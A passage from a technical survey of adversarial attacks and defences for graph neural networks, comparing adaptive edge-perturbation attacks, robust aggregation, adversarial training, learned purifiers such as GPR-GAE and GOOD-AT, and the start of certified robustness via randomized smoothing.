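The gradient of an eigenvector contains terms divided by the differences between eigenvalues, so if two eigenvalues are 3.00 and 2.99, the corresponding term is multiplied by 100. In the clean eight-node graph, the eigenvalue 3 occurs twice, so software that differentiates each eigenvector separately divides by zero. This comes from how the software computes the gradient and not from resistance to edits, because the rank-2 approximation itself changes smoothly.

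An evaluator who stops at the third step could mistake either fault for robustness. A simple check is to compare the new adaptive attack with edits computed for an ordinary GCN. If those edits do more damage, the adaptive attack is not yet working properly.

### Why the loss matters

Cross-entropy can draw a global attack towards nodes that the model already misclassifies. Suppose there are two classes, and an attacker can alter the model's output for only one of two nodes. The attacker could lower the probability of node A's true class from 0.10 to 0.01, or that of node B's true class from 0.55 to 0.45.

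Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. Attacking A would raise it by ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30, and attacking B by only ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses A, which leaves accuracy unchanged because A was already misclassified.

A loss based on the hyperbolic tangent of the margin reverses the order. The margin here is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A's margin falls from −2.20 to −4.60, where the curve is almost flat, so the loss grows by only 0.02. B's margin falls from 0.20 to −0.20 and the loss grows by 0.40, so the attacker chooses B and causes a new error.

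A local attack targets a single node, so the attacker cannot waste the budget on other targets, but cross-entropy has another drawback. Its gradient with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, where p is that class's probability. When the model is 99.9 per cent sure of the right answer, the gradient is only −0.001, and small numerical errors can outweigh it. The gradient of the plain margin between two class scores does not shrink as the model becomes more confident.

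### Measuring robustness across budgets

A defence may do well when an attacker changes 2 per cent of the edges and fail at 10 per cent, so a comparison at a single budget can mislead. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore measure the area under a curve. For every budget b, they take the lowest accuracy c(b) that any of the attacks achieved, and compare it with the accuracy a of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that uses only the node features. With a largest budget of B, the measure, which they call RAUC, is

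$$\mathrm{RAUC} = \frac{1}{B\,(1-a)} \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a\big)\, db$$

Here b₀ is the budget at which the curve falls to a, or B if it never does. A model that stays at 100 per cent accuracy scores 1, and the MLP scores 0.

For example, suppose the MLP's accuracy is 60 per cent and the largest budget is 15 per cent of the edges. A model whose accuracy falls steadily from 84 per cent to 60 per cent at half that budget scores 0.15, while one that stays at 84 per cent throughout scores 0.60.

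The MLP is a sensible baseline because no change to the edges can affect it. If a GNN performs worse than the MLP, the operator would do better to ignore the graph. In the experiments in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, an ordinary GCN fell below the MLP when the attacker changed about 10 per cent of the edges.

The choice also means that scores on different networks aren't comparable. Li and colleagues calculate that a model that kept the GCN's clean accuracy at every budget would score 0.61 on Cora but only 0.22 on Citeseer. If the GCN's clean accuracy is about 85 per cent on Cora and 75 per cent on Citeseer, the MLP's must be about 62 and 68 per cent. The edges would then add about 23 percentage points on Cora but only seven on Citeseer, so a defence has very little to protect on Citeseer.

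### What survives adaptive attacks

Li and colleagues reused the edited graphs from this study to test every defence against the edits designed for each of the others. The table shows RAUC for global evasion attacks with budgets of up to 15 per cent. "GCN's edits" are those designed for the undefended GCN, and "own edits" are those designed for the defence in that row. The lowest score is the worst result from any single set of edits, whichever model they were designed for.

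| Model | Cora, GCN's edits | Cora, own edits | Cora, lowest | Citeseer, GCN's edits | Citeseer, own edits | Citeseer, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GNNGuard | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| RGCN | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
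| GRAND | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Pro-GNN is missing because it would have to train again on the edited graph, which would turn the test into one of poisoning.

On Cora, a score difference of 0.10 corresponds to roughly four percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the budgets. Judged by the lowest scores, Soft-Median-GDC gains about four points over the undefended GCN, GRAND between three and four, GNNGuard about two and Jaccard-GCN less than one. RGCN gains nothing, and its score is within 0.03 of the GCN's for all eight sets of edits on Cora, which suggests that its variance weighting hardly affects the result. On Citeseer, no defence scores more than 0.03 above the GCN.

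GRAND's score on Cora is unusually steady, staying between 0.41 and 0.44 whichever model the edits were designed for. This helps against strong attacks, but the ordinary GCN does better against weak ones. Against the edits designed for SVD-GCN, the ordinary GCN scores 0.58 and GRAND scores 0.44.

The average drop is 40 per cent, but defences differ widely. In these evasion figures for Cora, switching from edits designed against the GCN to edits designed against the defence itself lowers the defence's score by 24 per cent on average. SVD-GCN loses 94 per cent, while the other five lose 10 per cent on average. Under poisoning, the seven defences lose 37 per cent on average, or 29 per cent without SVD-GCN. Knowing the defence therefore appears to help an attacker less under evasion than the 40 per cent average suggests, unless the defence has a fault as serious as SVD-GCN's.

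Local attacks do far more damage. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports results for adaptive local attacks on Citeseer at five increasing budgets. At the third, Soft-Median-GDC classified 56 per cent of the targets correctly, while Jaccard-GCN, GNNGuard, Pro-GNN, RGCN and GRAND managed between 7 and 18 per cent. At the fourth, its advantage almost disappeared, as it fell to 9 per cent and the others to 6 per cent or less.

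### Edited graphs as a minimum test

Writing a new attack for every defence takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published their edited graphs, which anyone can use to test a new defence without writing attack code. The collection contains about 2,700 graphs, made from Cora and Citeseer with five random splits of the data, and covers both evasion and poisoning. Mujkanovic and colleagues offer the test as a first look at a model's robustness, not as a replacement for a custom attack.

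A collection of edits that included none designed for SVD-GCN would not have revealed the weakness described in the previous section. SVD-GCN would have scored between 0.30 and 0.35 on Cora under evasion, about the same as the undefended GCN's lowest score, instead of 0.02.

Those edits hardly affect the other models. The undefended GCN scores 0.58 against them, close to its maximum of 0.61. A collection of graphs made for other models can't be relied on to include such edits by chance.

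The same gap appears in a poisoning defence by Li and colleagues, which relies on a pattern that attackers could avoid. Poisoning attacks concentrate on the nodes used for training. When Mettack changed 20 per cent of the edges in Cora, more than 98 per cent of its edits touched a training node, although only 19 per cent of the original edges do. The defence therefore trains the GCN on test nodes instead, with labels guessed by an MLP, and cuts the edges between the two groups. It scores between 0.45 and 0.47 on Cora, far above most other defences. But Li and colleagues concede that an attacker could easily get round it by spreading the edits over the whole graph, and the high score mostly shows that nobody in the collection had tried to.

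In the table, the edits that hurt Jaccard-GCN most are those designed for GNNGuard. They lower Jaccard-GCN's score on Cora to 0.34, compared with 0.36 for the edits designed for Jaccard-GCN itself. This is probably because GNNGuard also filters by similarity, so edits that get past its cut-off tend to get past the Jaccard filter too. Since even a custom attack by experienced evaluators was not the strongest available, a new defence should be tested against both the ready-made graphs and an attack written for it.

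### Is such an attacker realistic?

Critics can fairly object that real attackers seldom have a model's parameters. Ngo and colleagues call white-box access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption", although their benchmark also includes attacks optimised directly against defended models. An operator who wants to know how much damage a typical fraudster will do may learn more from testing with weaker attacks.

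Adaptive attacks matter because a claim that a defence makes a model robust covers all edits within the budget. Any attack gives only an upper bound on the model's worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack gives a looser one, so the strongest available attack is the right way to test the claim.

Some of these attacks also need less than "full knowledge". Even without the model's parameters, an attacker can estimate which edits the Jaccard filter and SVD-GCN would let through. Knowing that the operator uses the defence helps more, and published papers and code describe how it works. An attacker may not even need to know exactly which defence is in place, since edits designed for GNNGuard also work on Jaccard-GCN.

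The columns for the GCN's edits are more relevant to an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. On Cora, Jaccard-GCN, GRAND, Soft-Median-GDC and GNNGuard keep accuracy about three to five points above the undefended GCN's under these edits. These attacks still use the true labels and a trained GCN, so a weaker attacker would do less damage to all the models. A filter that takes little compute may be worth having against such attackers, as long as the operator does not rely on it against a determined one.

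### Testing a defence against its own inventors' attacks

Researchers who design an adaptive attack against their own defence have little reason to make the attack strong. Li and colleagues attacked their own evasion defence, GOOD-AT, with two versions of PGD. GOOD-AT trains several small networks to recognise adversarial edges and deletes any edge that at least one of them flags. The first attack runs PGD as usual but discards flagged edges when it samples the final graph. The second adds the detectors' output to the loss so that the search itself avoids suspicious edges.

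GOOD-AT lost some accuracy to two attacks adapted to it but kept a clear lead over an undefended GCN. When ordinary PGD changed 15 per cent of the edges in Cora, the GCN's accuracy was 66.4 per cent and GOOD-AT's was 81.6 per cent. GOOD-AT's accuracy fell to 76.5 per cent when the attacker discarded edges that the defence flagged, and to 78.6 per cent when the attacker changed the loss.

Li and colleagues hypothesize, without proof, that this results from a trade-off in which the more damage an edge does, the less it resembles a genuine one and the easier it is to detect. This is plausible for GOOD-AT, because an edit that passes its detectors acts on an ordinary GCN and must harm that GCN to succeed. It doesn't hold for defences in general, since the edits that destroy SVD-GCN barely affect a GCN.

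A simpler explanation is that the attacks were too weak. The attack that changed the loss used more information about the detectors than the one that discarded edges at the end, yet it did less damage. This suggests that a better-tuned attack, or a gradient-free search such as EvA, could lower GOOD-AT's accuracy further.

### Current practice

Adaptive tests have become more common, but their quality varies. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) proposes a method for removing suspect edges and describes two threat models. One is a white-box adaptive attack, and the other is poisoning by an attacker who sees the graph and labels but not the defence.

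*GPromptShield* (2026) protects graph prompt tuning, which adapts a pretrained GNN to a new task by learning a small addition to its input. It tests its defence on the ready-made graphs, which it describes as a minimum standard for adaptive robustness. This is a better test than Mettack or random edits alone, but it could miss a weakness like SVD-GCN's because none of these graphs was designed to attack GPromptShield.

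*RGDM* (2026) generates synthetic graph structures to help train another defence, SG-GSR. Its main experiments follow the common practice of attacking the graph before applying the defence. An appendix adds a poisoning test in which the attacker knows about the defence and edits the final combined graph before SG-GSR trains on it. Adding RGDM raised accuracy on Cora from 74.5 to 76.9 per cent. The paper rightly limits its conclusion to the attacks and the single budget it tested. Because the edits come after the synthetic structures are complete, the test doesn't show whether an attacker could manipulate the generator.

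Other new defences are still published without an adaptive attack in their main experiments. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, score each edge by how much removing it would change a measure of the graph's complexity, and delete the highest-scoring edges. When Mettack poisoned 25 per cent of the edges in Cora, deleting these edges raised a GCN's accuracy from 53.1 to 83.0 per cent, close to its accuracy of 83.7 per cent on the clean graph.

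None of the attacks in those experiments was designed to keep the scores low. The scores depend only on the graph, the node features and labels obtained by clustering the nodes. An attacker who can see the graph could therefore compute them without access to the model and choose harmful edges that score below the cut-off. Jaccard-GCN also looked strong until someone tested it against an attack designed to evade it in a similar way.

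## Do robust aggregation, adversarial training or learned purification hold up better?

An attacker who knows a filter's fixed rule can try to evade it. Robust aggregation instead limits how far any neighbour can move a node's representation. Adversarial training exposes the model to attacks as it learns, and learned purification trains a separate network to remove suspicious edges.

*Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (Lee and Park, 2025) compared all three on Cora under evasion attacks that used each model's own gradients. At the largest budget, its purifier, GPR-GAE, kept 64 per cent accuracy, while the best results for robust aggregation and adversarial training were about 48 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that one approach is ahead, but it comes from the purifier's inventors, and a better search for adversarial edits might lower accuracy further.

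### Replacing the mean with a median

Suppose a node and its three neighbours contribute the values 1, 1, 1 and −4, and a positive result means the correct class. The mean is −0.25, so one extreme neighbour causes an error. The median is 1. Replacing −4 with −4,000 would lower the mean to about −999 and leave the median unchanged. The median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible, which means extreme values can't move it arbitrarily far while they are in the minority.

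*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* introduced the soft median, a weighted mean in which values far from the median count for little. A neighbour with features $x_v$ gets the weight

$$w_v = \frac{e^{-\|x_v - \bar{x}\|/(T\sqrt{D})}}{\sum_u e^{-\|x_u - \bar{x}\|/(T\sqrt{D})}}$$

where x̄ contains the median of each feature, D is the number of features, and T is a constant called the temperature. In the example, the value −4 is at a distance of 5 from the median and the others are at 0. With T = 1, its weight is 0.002 and the result is 0.99. With T = 5, its weight is 0.11 and the result is 0.45. As T grows further, the soft median approaches the plain mean.

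Most nodes in a citation network have too few neighbours for a reliable median. Soft-Median-GDC, the full model, therefore simulates a random walk that keeps returning to the node, links the node to the 64 nodes the walk visits most, and takes the soft median over those. This could also help the attacker, because an adversarial edge leads the walk to the new neighbour's neighbours, which may then join the aggregation.

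In Lee and Park's tests on Cora, PR-BCD with a budget of 0.5 lowered accuracy from 77.4 to 48.2 per cent for Soft-Median-GDC and from 79.4 to 29.3 per cent for an undefended GCN. They set the budget relative to the degrees of the test nodes, and 0.5 allows about 260 edge changes for 270 test nodes.

The 19-point gap is much larger than the average gain of about four points in the previous section's adaptive tests. Those tests used smaller budgets and a carefully tuned GCN with a dropout rate of 0.9, whereas Lee and Park's GCN uses 0.5. Part of the gap may therefore come from a weaker baseline.

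### Neighbours that are not extreme

A median offers no more protection than a mean if the neighbours an attacker adds look ordinary. If every contribution is +1 or −1, both the median and the mean for a node with d genuine neighbours turn negative once more than d + 1 adversarial neighbours join it.

Outliers can also shift the median before they reach a majority, because genuine neighbours differ from each other. The median of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 is 0.9. Adding one value of −4 lowers it to 0.8, a second lowers it to 0.7 and a third to 0.6. A fourth lowers it to −1.7. *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* calls this shift estimation bias and argues that it explains why the soft median and similar methods lose so much accuracy as the attack budget grows.

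The paper's own model, RUNG, chooses node representations f that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \rho\left(\left\|\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right\|\right) + \lambda \sum_i \big\|f_i - f_i^{(0)}\big\|^2$$

The first sum runs over the edges and makes neighbours similar. The second keeps each node close to $f_i^{(0)}$, which the model computes from the node's own features.

The function ρ determines how strongly a neighbour at distance y pulls on a node. The pull grows with distance if ρ(y) = y², as in a mean, and is the same at every distance if ρ(y) = y, as in a median. RUNG uses a function whose pull is 1 − y/γ up to a distance of γ and zero beyond it. With γ = 2, a neighbour at a distance of 0.3 pulls with a strength of 0.85 and one at 1.8 with a strength of 0.1, while an outlier at a distance of about 5 has no effect.

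RUNG solves this problem by repeated weighted averaging. Each weight depends only on the two nodes that the edge joins, so the computation per round grows in proportion to the number of edges. To measure the bias, the paper compares the aggregated features on the clean and attacked graphs. RUNG's bias was nearly zero at attack budgets where a version with ρ(y) = y was clearly biased.

An informed attacker would have to find neighbours closer than γ that still push the node towards another class. RUNG could also ignore genuine neighbours, because they may be further than γ from a node whose own features point to the wrong class. Lee and Park did not include RUNG in their comparison, so it is unclear how it would compare with a learned purifier under the same attack.

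### Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that work well on the worst graph within a budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde{A} \in \mathcal{B}(A)}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{A}, X)_v,\ y_v\big)$$

𝓑(A) is the set of graphs that the attacker can reach from A, and the sum runs over the n nodes with labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so an attack such as PR-BCD stands in for it. Lee and Park use a procedure from Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*:

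1. Train a classifier on the few labelled nodes, and use its predictions as labels for the other training nodes. These are called pseudo-labels.
2. Train the final model on the clean graph for ten epochs.
3. In every later epoch, run 20 steps of the attack against the current parameters, with a budget of 0.2.
4. Update the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked graph, and return to step 3.

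Training stops after 3,000 epochs at most, so it can involve nearly 60,000 attack steps.

### Remembering the clean graph

A model can look robust in an evasion test because it has already seen the clean graph. In the usual experiment, the training graph includes the test nodes and all their edges, but not their labels. After training, the attacker edits this same graph. A defender could achieve perfect robustness by storing the clean graph and ignoring the edited one, but this method would fail for any node that appeared later.

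Pseudo-labels can produce the same effect without a stored graph. Suppose a classifier assigns pseudo-labels to all nodes, including the test nodes, while the graph is still clean. A second network that ignores the edges can learn these labels from the features, since few papers contain exactly the same words. It can then match the first classifier's accuracy on the test nodes, and no edge change can lower that accuracy.

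To prevent this, Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes from the training graph, as Akhondzadeh and colleagues later did when they tested EvA. Lee and Park held out a random tenth of the nodes for testing in the same way. A test node's edges may then already be corrupted when the model first receives the node. This is also closer to fraud detection, where the account being checked may be new.

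### What adversarial training gains

With the test nodes removed, adversarial training helps only some models. The table shows accuracy on Cora under PR-BCD with a budget of 0.5. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP mixes features over ten rounds with fixed weights, and GPRGNN does the same with learned ones.

| Model | Ordinary training | Pseudo-labels | Pseudo-labels and adversarial training |
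|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.3% | 37.2% | 34.6% |
| APPNP | 32.6% | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| GAT | 21.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% |
| GPRGNN | 33.1% | 36.8% | 48.5% |

Pseudo-labels account for the whole improvement in the GCN and APPNP. Comparing adversarial training only with ordinary training would make that improvement look like an effect of the attacks. GAT and GPRGNN gained 14 and 12 points from the adversarial examples themselves, probably because GAT can adjust how much each neighbour counts, and GPRGNN how much each round of mixing counts.

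GPRGNN's filter shows how this works. It computes

$$H = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H^{(0)}$$

where H⁽⁰⁾ contains values computed from each node's own features and training determines the weights γ. In the eight-node graph, the adversarial edge reduced node 4's value from 1 to 0.67 after one round of mixing and to 0.65 after two. A two-layer GCN has to use the last of these. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, GPRGNN would get 0.86.

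The adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 79.5 per cent accuracy on the clean graph, compared with 81.1 per cent for the version with pseudo-labels only. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Under attack with a budget of 0.1, the adversarially trained model reached 68.0 per cent.

Li and colleagues object that adversarial training can teach a model something false. Small pixel changes don't turn a photo of a cat into a photo of a dog. But an edit budget for the whole graph doesn't limit the changes to any single node, so an attack could delete both of a node's edges and connect it to five nodes of another class. The model would then learn to give the old label to a neighbourhood typical of the other class.

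Gosch and colleagues address this by also limiting the changes at each node in proportion to its degree. Their attack, LR-BCD, is a variant of PR-BCD with this limit. When Lee and Park used LR-BCD for both training and testing, adversarial training did help the GCN. The GCN reached 52.6 per cent at a budget of 0.5, compared with 48.4 per cent for pseudo-labels alone.

The objection is strongest where edges partly define the label, as with membership of a social community. In a citation network, new citations don't change what a paper is about, so the model may learn to rely more on each paper's words.

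### Training a detector instead of the classifier

Li and colleagues use adversarial examples to train an edge detector and leave the classifier alone. They treat adversarial edges as out of distribution, meaning that they come from a different source than the graph's ordinary edges. Earlier filters test for one chosen symptom of this, such as dissimilar features, while their defence, GOOD-AT, learns the difference from examples:

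1. Train a GCN on the clean graph and freeze it.
2. Attack it with PGD up to 20 times. PGD samples its final edits at random, so each attack produces a different graph.
3. For each attacked graph, train a small network to distinguish the attacker's edges from the original ones. Its input is the GCN's output for both nodes, along with their original features in case the attack has distorted the output.
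4. Before making predictions, delete every edge that at least one detector flags.

The rule in the last step could delete many genuine edges. If 20 detectors each independently flagged 1 per cent of genuine edges by mistake, they would delete 18 per cent in total. On Cora, the detectors' errors evidently overlap more than independent errors would, since clean accuracy was 85.3 per cent with 20 detectors and 84.5 per cent with five. On clean graphs in Lee and Park's tests, GOOD-AT was 3.4 points less accurate than an undefended GCN on Citeseer and 2.1 points less accurate on Pubmed.

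GOOD-AT's accuracy on Cora was 76.5 per cent under the stronger of the two adaptive attacks from the previous section, about five points lower than under ordinary PGD. But elsewhere in the same paper, GOOD-AT with 20 detectors scores only 76.8 per cent under ordinary PGD at the same 15 per cent budget, so the adaptive attack may have reduced accuracy hardly any more than ordinary PGD does.

GOOD-AT also did well on the ready-made perturbed graphs of Mujkanovic and colleagues, though none of those edits were designed to attack it. On Cora, its RAUC, which measures robustness across attack budgets, was between 0.54 and 0.58 for all eight sets of edits, close to the ceiling of 0.61.

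Li and colleagues also trained the GCN and the detectors without the test nodes. Under ordinary PGD with a budget of 10 per cent, GOOD-AT's accuracy on Cora was 76.0 per cent, compared with 70.3 for the Jaccard filter, 67.2 for Soft-Median-GDC and 59.3 for the GCN. GOOD-AT's robustness therefore doesn't depend on memorising clean edges, at least against an attacker who doesn't know about the detectors.

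### GPR-GAE

Lee and Park argue that adversarial training requires one model to do too much. Allowing more adversarial edits during training improves robustness but leaves fewer nodes with clean neighbourhoods to learn from. They therefore train an ordinary classifier on the clean graph and a separate purifier without labels. The purifier is a graph autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a graph, here from a damaged copy.

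Lee and Park train GPR-GAE by damaging the graph at random in each epoch. For a graph with 1,000 edges, they add 1,500 random ones, hide a fifth of the edges of each kind, and assign random weights, which differ by up to a factor of three, to the 2,000 edges that remain. GPR-GAE learns to score the original edges high and the added ones low. Most random pairs of papers are on different topics, so the added edges resemble those attackers tend to choose.

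An ordinary GCN-based autoencoder has difficulty with this task because mixing makes connected nodes more alike. In the eight-node graph, the values of nodes 4 and 5 go from +1 and −1 to +0.65 and −0.65 after two rounds. The adversarial edge makes the two nodes look more like genuine neighbours.

GPR-GAE instead describes each node with eight filters, which reach between zero and seven steps:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\, \bar{A}^m X W, \qquad k = 0, \dots, 7$$

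Here Ā is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-connections, and training determines W and the weights γ. A weight can be negative, so one filter might subtract a node's own features and emphasise those of nodes two steps away. GPR-GAE joins the eight results into one vector per node. A small network then uses the vectors of two connected nodes to estimate the probability that their edge is genuine.

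At test time, GPR-GAE repeats this several times:

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\big(f(A^{(t)}) - A^{(t)}\big)$$

where f returns the new edge scores. Lee and Park set α to 1, so each pass replaces the old edge weights with the new scores. A lower weight for an adversarial edge means less contamination of the node vectors, which makes the next pass more reliable. The process stops when the weights barely change, or after five passes. The classifier then uses the weighted graph directly, without a cut-off. The published cost estimate counts only existing edges, so GPR-GAE apparently can't restore an edge that the attacker deleted.

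Lee and Park prove that the passes converge if f shrinks the distance between any two graphs to at most L times its previous value, for some constant L below 1. In 100 pairs of graphs with randomly added edges, the largest ratio was 0.40 on Cora and at most 0.46 on the other networks, but random pairs are not the worst case. If the assumption held exactly, every attacked graph would also converge to the same result as the clean one, and attacks would have no effect. Attacks do have an effect, so the case for GPR-GAE depends on the experiments.

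### How GPR-GAE did under attack

All the calculations in GPR-GAE are smooth, so an attacker can compute gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Lee and Park did this with PR-BCD, after trying eight loss functions and three block sizes to find a strong version of the attack. The table shows accuracy on Cora:

| Model | Clean | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
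| GCN, no defence | 79.4% | 60.1% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 77.4% | 67.3% | 60.0% | 48.2% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 79.5% | 68.0% | 61.1% | 48.5% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 61.3% |
| GPRGNN with GPR-GAE | 81.6% | 77.0% | 70.6% | 64.2% |

GPR-GAE was clearly the most accurate at every budget and lost little or no accuracy on the clean graph. When the attacker also faced a limit at each node, GPRGNN with GPR-GAE was still 75.6 per cent accurate at the largest budget. GPR-GAE also outperformed ordinary and adversarially trained models on Citeseer, Cora ML, Pubmed and the heterophilous network Chameleon.

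The attack may have been weaker against GPR-GAE than against the other models. If each pass shrinks differences to 40 per cent of their size, five passes shrink the effect of a small change in an edge's weight to about 1 per cent, and the attacker's gradient shrinks with it. Attacks on GPR-GAE also need so much memory that Lee and Park considered PGD impractical even on Citeseer. On Cora, they ran PR-BCD with blocks of 10,000 of the roughly 3.7 million node pairs.

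Lee and Park suggest that the memory requirement could be an advantage of their defence, GPR-GAE. The requirement limits gradient attacks but not a search such as EvA, which needs only predictions, so EvA would be an obvious next test for GPR-GAE.

The comparison with other purifiers is weaker evidence, because Lee and Park computed the edits for an undefended GCN and then applied them to each defence. These are the results with a budget of 0.5:

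| Model | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked | Pubmed, clean | Pubmed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, no defence | 71.5% | 25.3% | 75.1% | 24.1% |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 71.7% | 37.5% | 73.9% | 40.2% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8% | 40.6% | 74.3% | 36.0% |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% | 68.9% |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 71.2% | 66.4% | 75.1% | 72.0% |

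SVD-GCN beats Soft-Median-GDC by 21 points on attacked Pubmed. When attacks are designed for SVD-GCN, however, it does far worse than Soft-Median-GDC. GPR-GAE's lead over GOOD-AT could also change if attacks were designed for each of them.

GPR-GAE also needs a clean graph to learn from, because a purifier trained on a poisoned graph learns to treat the attacker's edges as genuine. In poisoning tests by Jia and colleagues, Mettack changed 25 per cent of Cora's edges before training, and accuracy was 56.2 per cent with GPR-GAE and 53.1 per cent for the GCN alone. On Flickr, accuracy was 30.9 per cent with GPR-GAE and 36.9 per cent without it.

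*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* reports 65.4 per cent for GPR-GAE on Cora at the same budget. It reports only 66.1 per cent on the clean graph, where Jia and colleagues measured 84.5, so the two papers must have set up GPR-GAE very differently. Lee and Park designed GPR-GAE to defend against evasion attacks, so neither result contradicts theirs.

### Scoring edges with a generalisation bound

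KCES, Jia and colleagues' defence from the previous section, deletes the edges that most affect a measure of the graph's complexity. This measure comes from a bound on the test error of a simple two-layer GNN.

To compute it, KCES mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours and scales the result to length one, which gives a vector $\tilde{x}_i$ for each node. It then compares all pairs of nodes:

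$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^{\top}\tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi}, \qquad \mathrm{GKC} = \frac{2\, y^{\top} H^{-1} y}{N}$$

The vector y contains the labels from clustering, and N is the number of nodes. The complexity is high when nodes with similar mixed features have different labels.

If two nodes have the labels +1 and −1 and their vectors are at right angles, the complexity is 4. An edge between them mixes their features, and if this raises the dot product of their vectors to 0.9, the complexity rises to 17.5. With equal labels and the same dot product, it would be only 2.3. An edge between two classes can therefore raise the complexity a lot, and deleting it would reverse the increase.

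The bound gives less support to this defence than it might seem to. KCES ranks edges by the size of the change and ignores its sign, so an edge that lowers the complexity can score as high as one that raises it. Jia and colleagues prove that the test error after deleting an edge is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KC}} + \varepsilon$$

where KC is the edge's score and ε is small for large graphs. The guarantee becomes weaker as the score rises, so it gives no reason to delete high-scoring edges.

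Experiments support deleting the edges with high scores. Mettack increased the number of these edges, and deleting them worked better than deleting random edges, while deleting edges with low scores worked worst. Jia and colleagues use a validation set to choose the share of edges to delete, between 10 and 90 per cent. The number of clusters hardly matters, as accuracy on Cora under Mettack stayed between 79.9 and 81.3 per cent with two to 30 clusters.

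All the main experiments test KCES against poisoning attacks that were not adapted to it. On Cora, KCES had an accuracy of 84.0 per cent on the clean graph. With a budget of 25 per cent of the edges, the most damaging attack was MINMAX, which reduced accuracy to 78.4 per cent. MINMAX, a method by Xu and colleagues, retrains the model during the attack. On Ogbn-Arxiv, accuracy fell from 69.3 per cent on the clean graph to 58.6 per cent when PR-BCD changed 10 per cent of the edges.

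These figures are higher than GPR-GAE's but come from an easier test. A defender could also run KCES on a graph edited after training, but how well it would work there is unknown.

### Reusing a detector on other graphs

GOOD-AT and GPR-GAE have to learn from each new graph. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* proposes ProGAP, which trains a detector once on a large graph and then adapts it to others. Like GOOD-AT, ProGAP generates adversarial edges with PGD and learns to recognise them. It scores an edge by combining the cosine similarity of the two nodes' features with the output of a network that uses GCN representations.

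On a new graph, ProGAP keeps the detector's parameters fixed and learns two short vectors, called prompts, which it adds to the features of nodes that attackers are likely to target. One prompt is for nodes with few neighbours and the other is for nodes that differ from their neighbours. Nodes connected mainly to these nodes also receive the prompts. ProGAP then deletes edges with low scores and adjusts the prompts to improve the final classifier.

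The detector transfers well. After training on a network of computer products, ProGAP was 77.7 per cent accurate on Cora when Mettack poisoned 25 per cent of the edges. Adapting it to Cora took about four seconds, compared with 29 for GPR-GAE. Both parts of the score contribute to accuracy. Under another poisoning attack on Cora, accuracy fell from 76.9 per cent with the full method to 65.7 without cosine similarity and 60.5 without the GCN-based network.

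For evasion, the paper reports one set of results under what it calls adaptive attacks. Under these attacks on Cora, ProGAP's accuracy was 71.5 per cent, compared with 63.2 per cent for Soft-Median-GDC and 59.0 per cent for the undefended GCN. ProGAP's accuracy on the clean graph was 80.5 per cent in the main experiments.

It is hard to tell how strong this test was. The paper doesn't state the attack budget with the results, and although it says the attacker has complete knowledge of ProGAP, it also describes the attacks as targeting "classical defenses". The GRAND baseline also seems to have failed. Its accuracy on Cora ML is 27.8 per cent under both evasion and poisoning, with almost no variation between runs, which suggests that it assigned every node to the same class.

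## What can be proved about robustness to edge changes?

A certificate proves that no edit within a stated budget can change a given prediction, whereas an attack can only show that a model fails. Suppose an attack with a budget of three edges flips 30 of a model's 100 predictions, and a certificate for the same budget covers 45. Then between 45 and 70 of the predictions are robust. The remaining 25 are undecided, because a better attack might flip them or a better proof might cover them.

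A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof only shows that the allowed edge changes cannot alter it. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of nodes that are both certified and correctly classified.

### Voting over randomly edited graphs

It is hard to prove anything about a GNN by following an edge change through all its layers. Randomized smoothing avoids this by looking only at the model's outputs. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, were the first to apply it to GNNs. Their method makes many random copies of the graph, runs the GNN on each, and assigns each node the class that wins the most votes:

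$$g(A) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(\phi(A)) = c\big]$$

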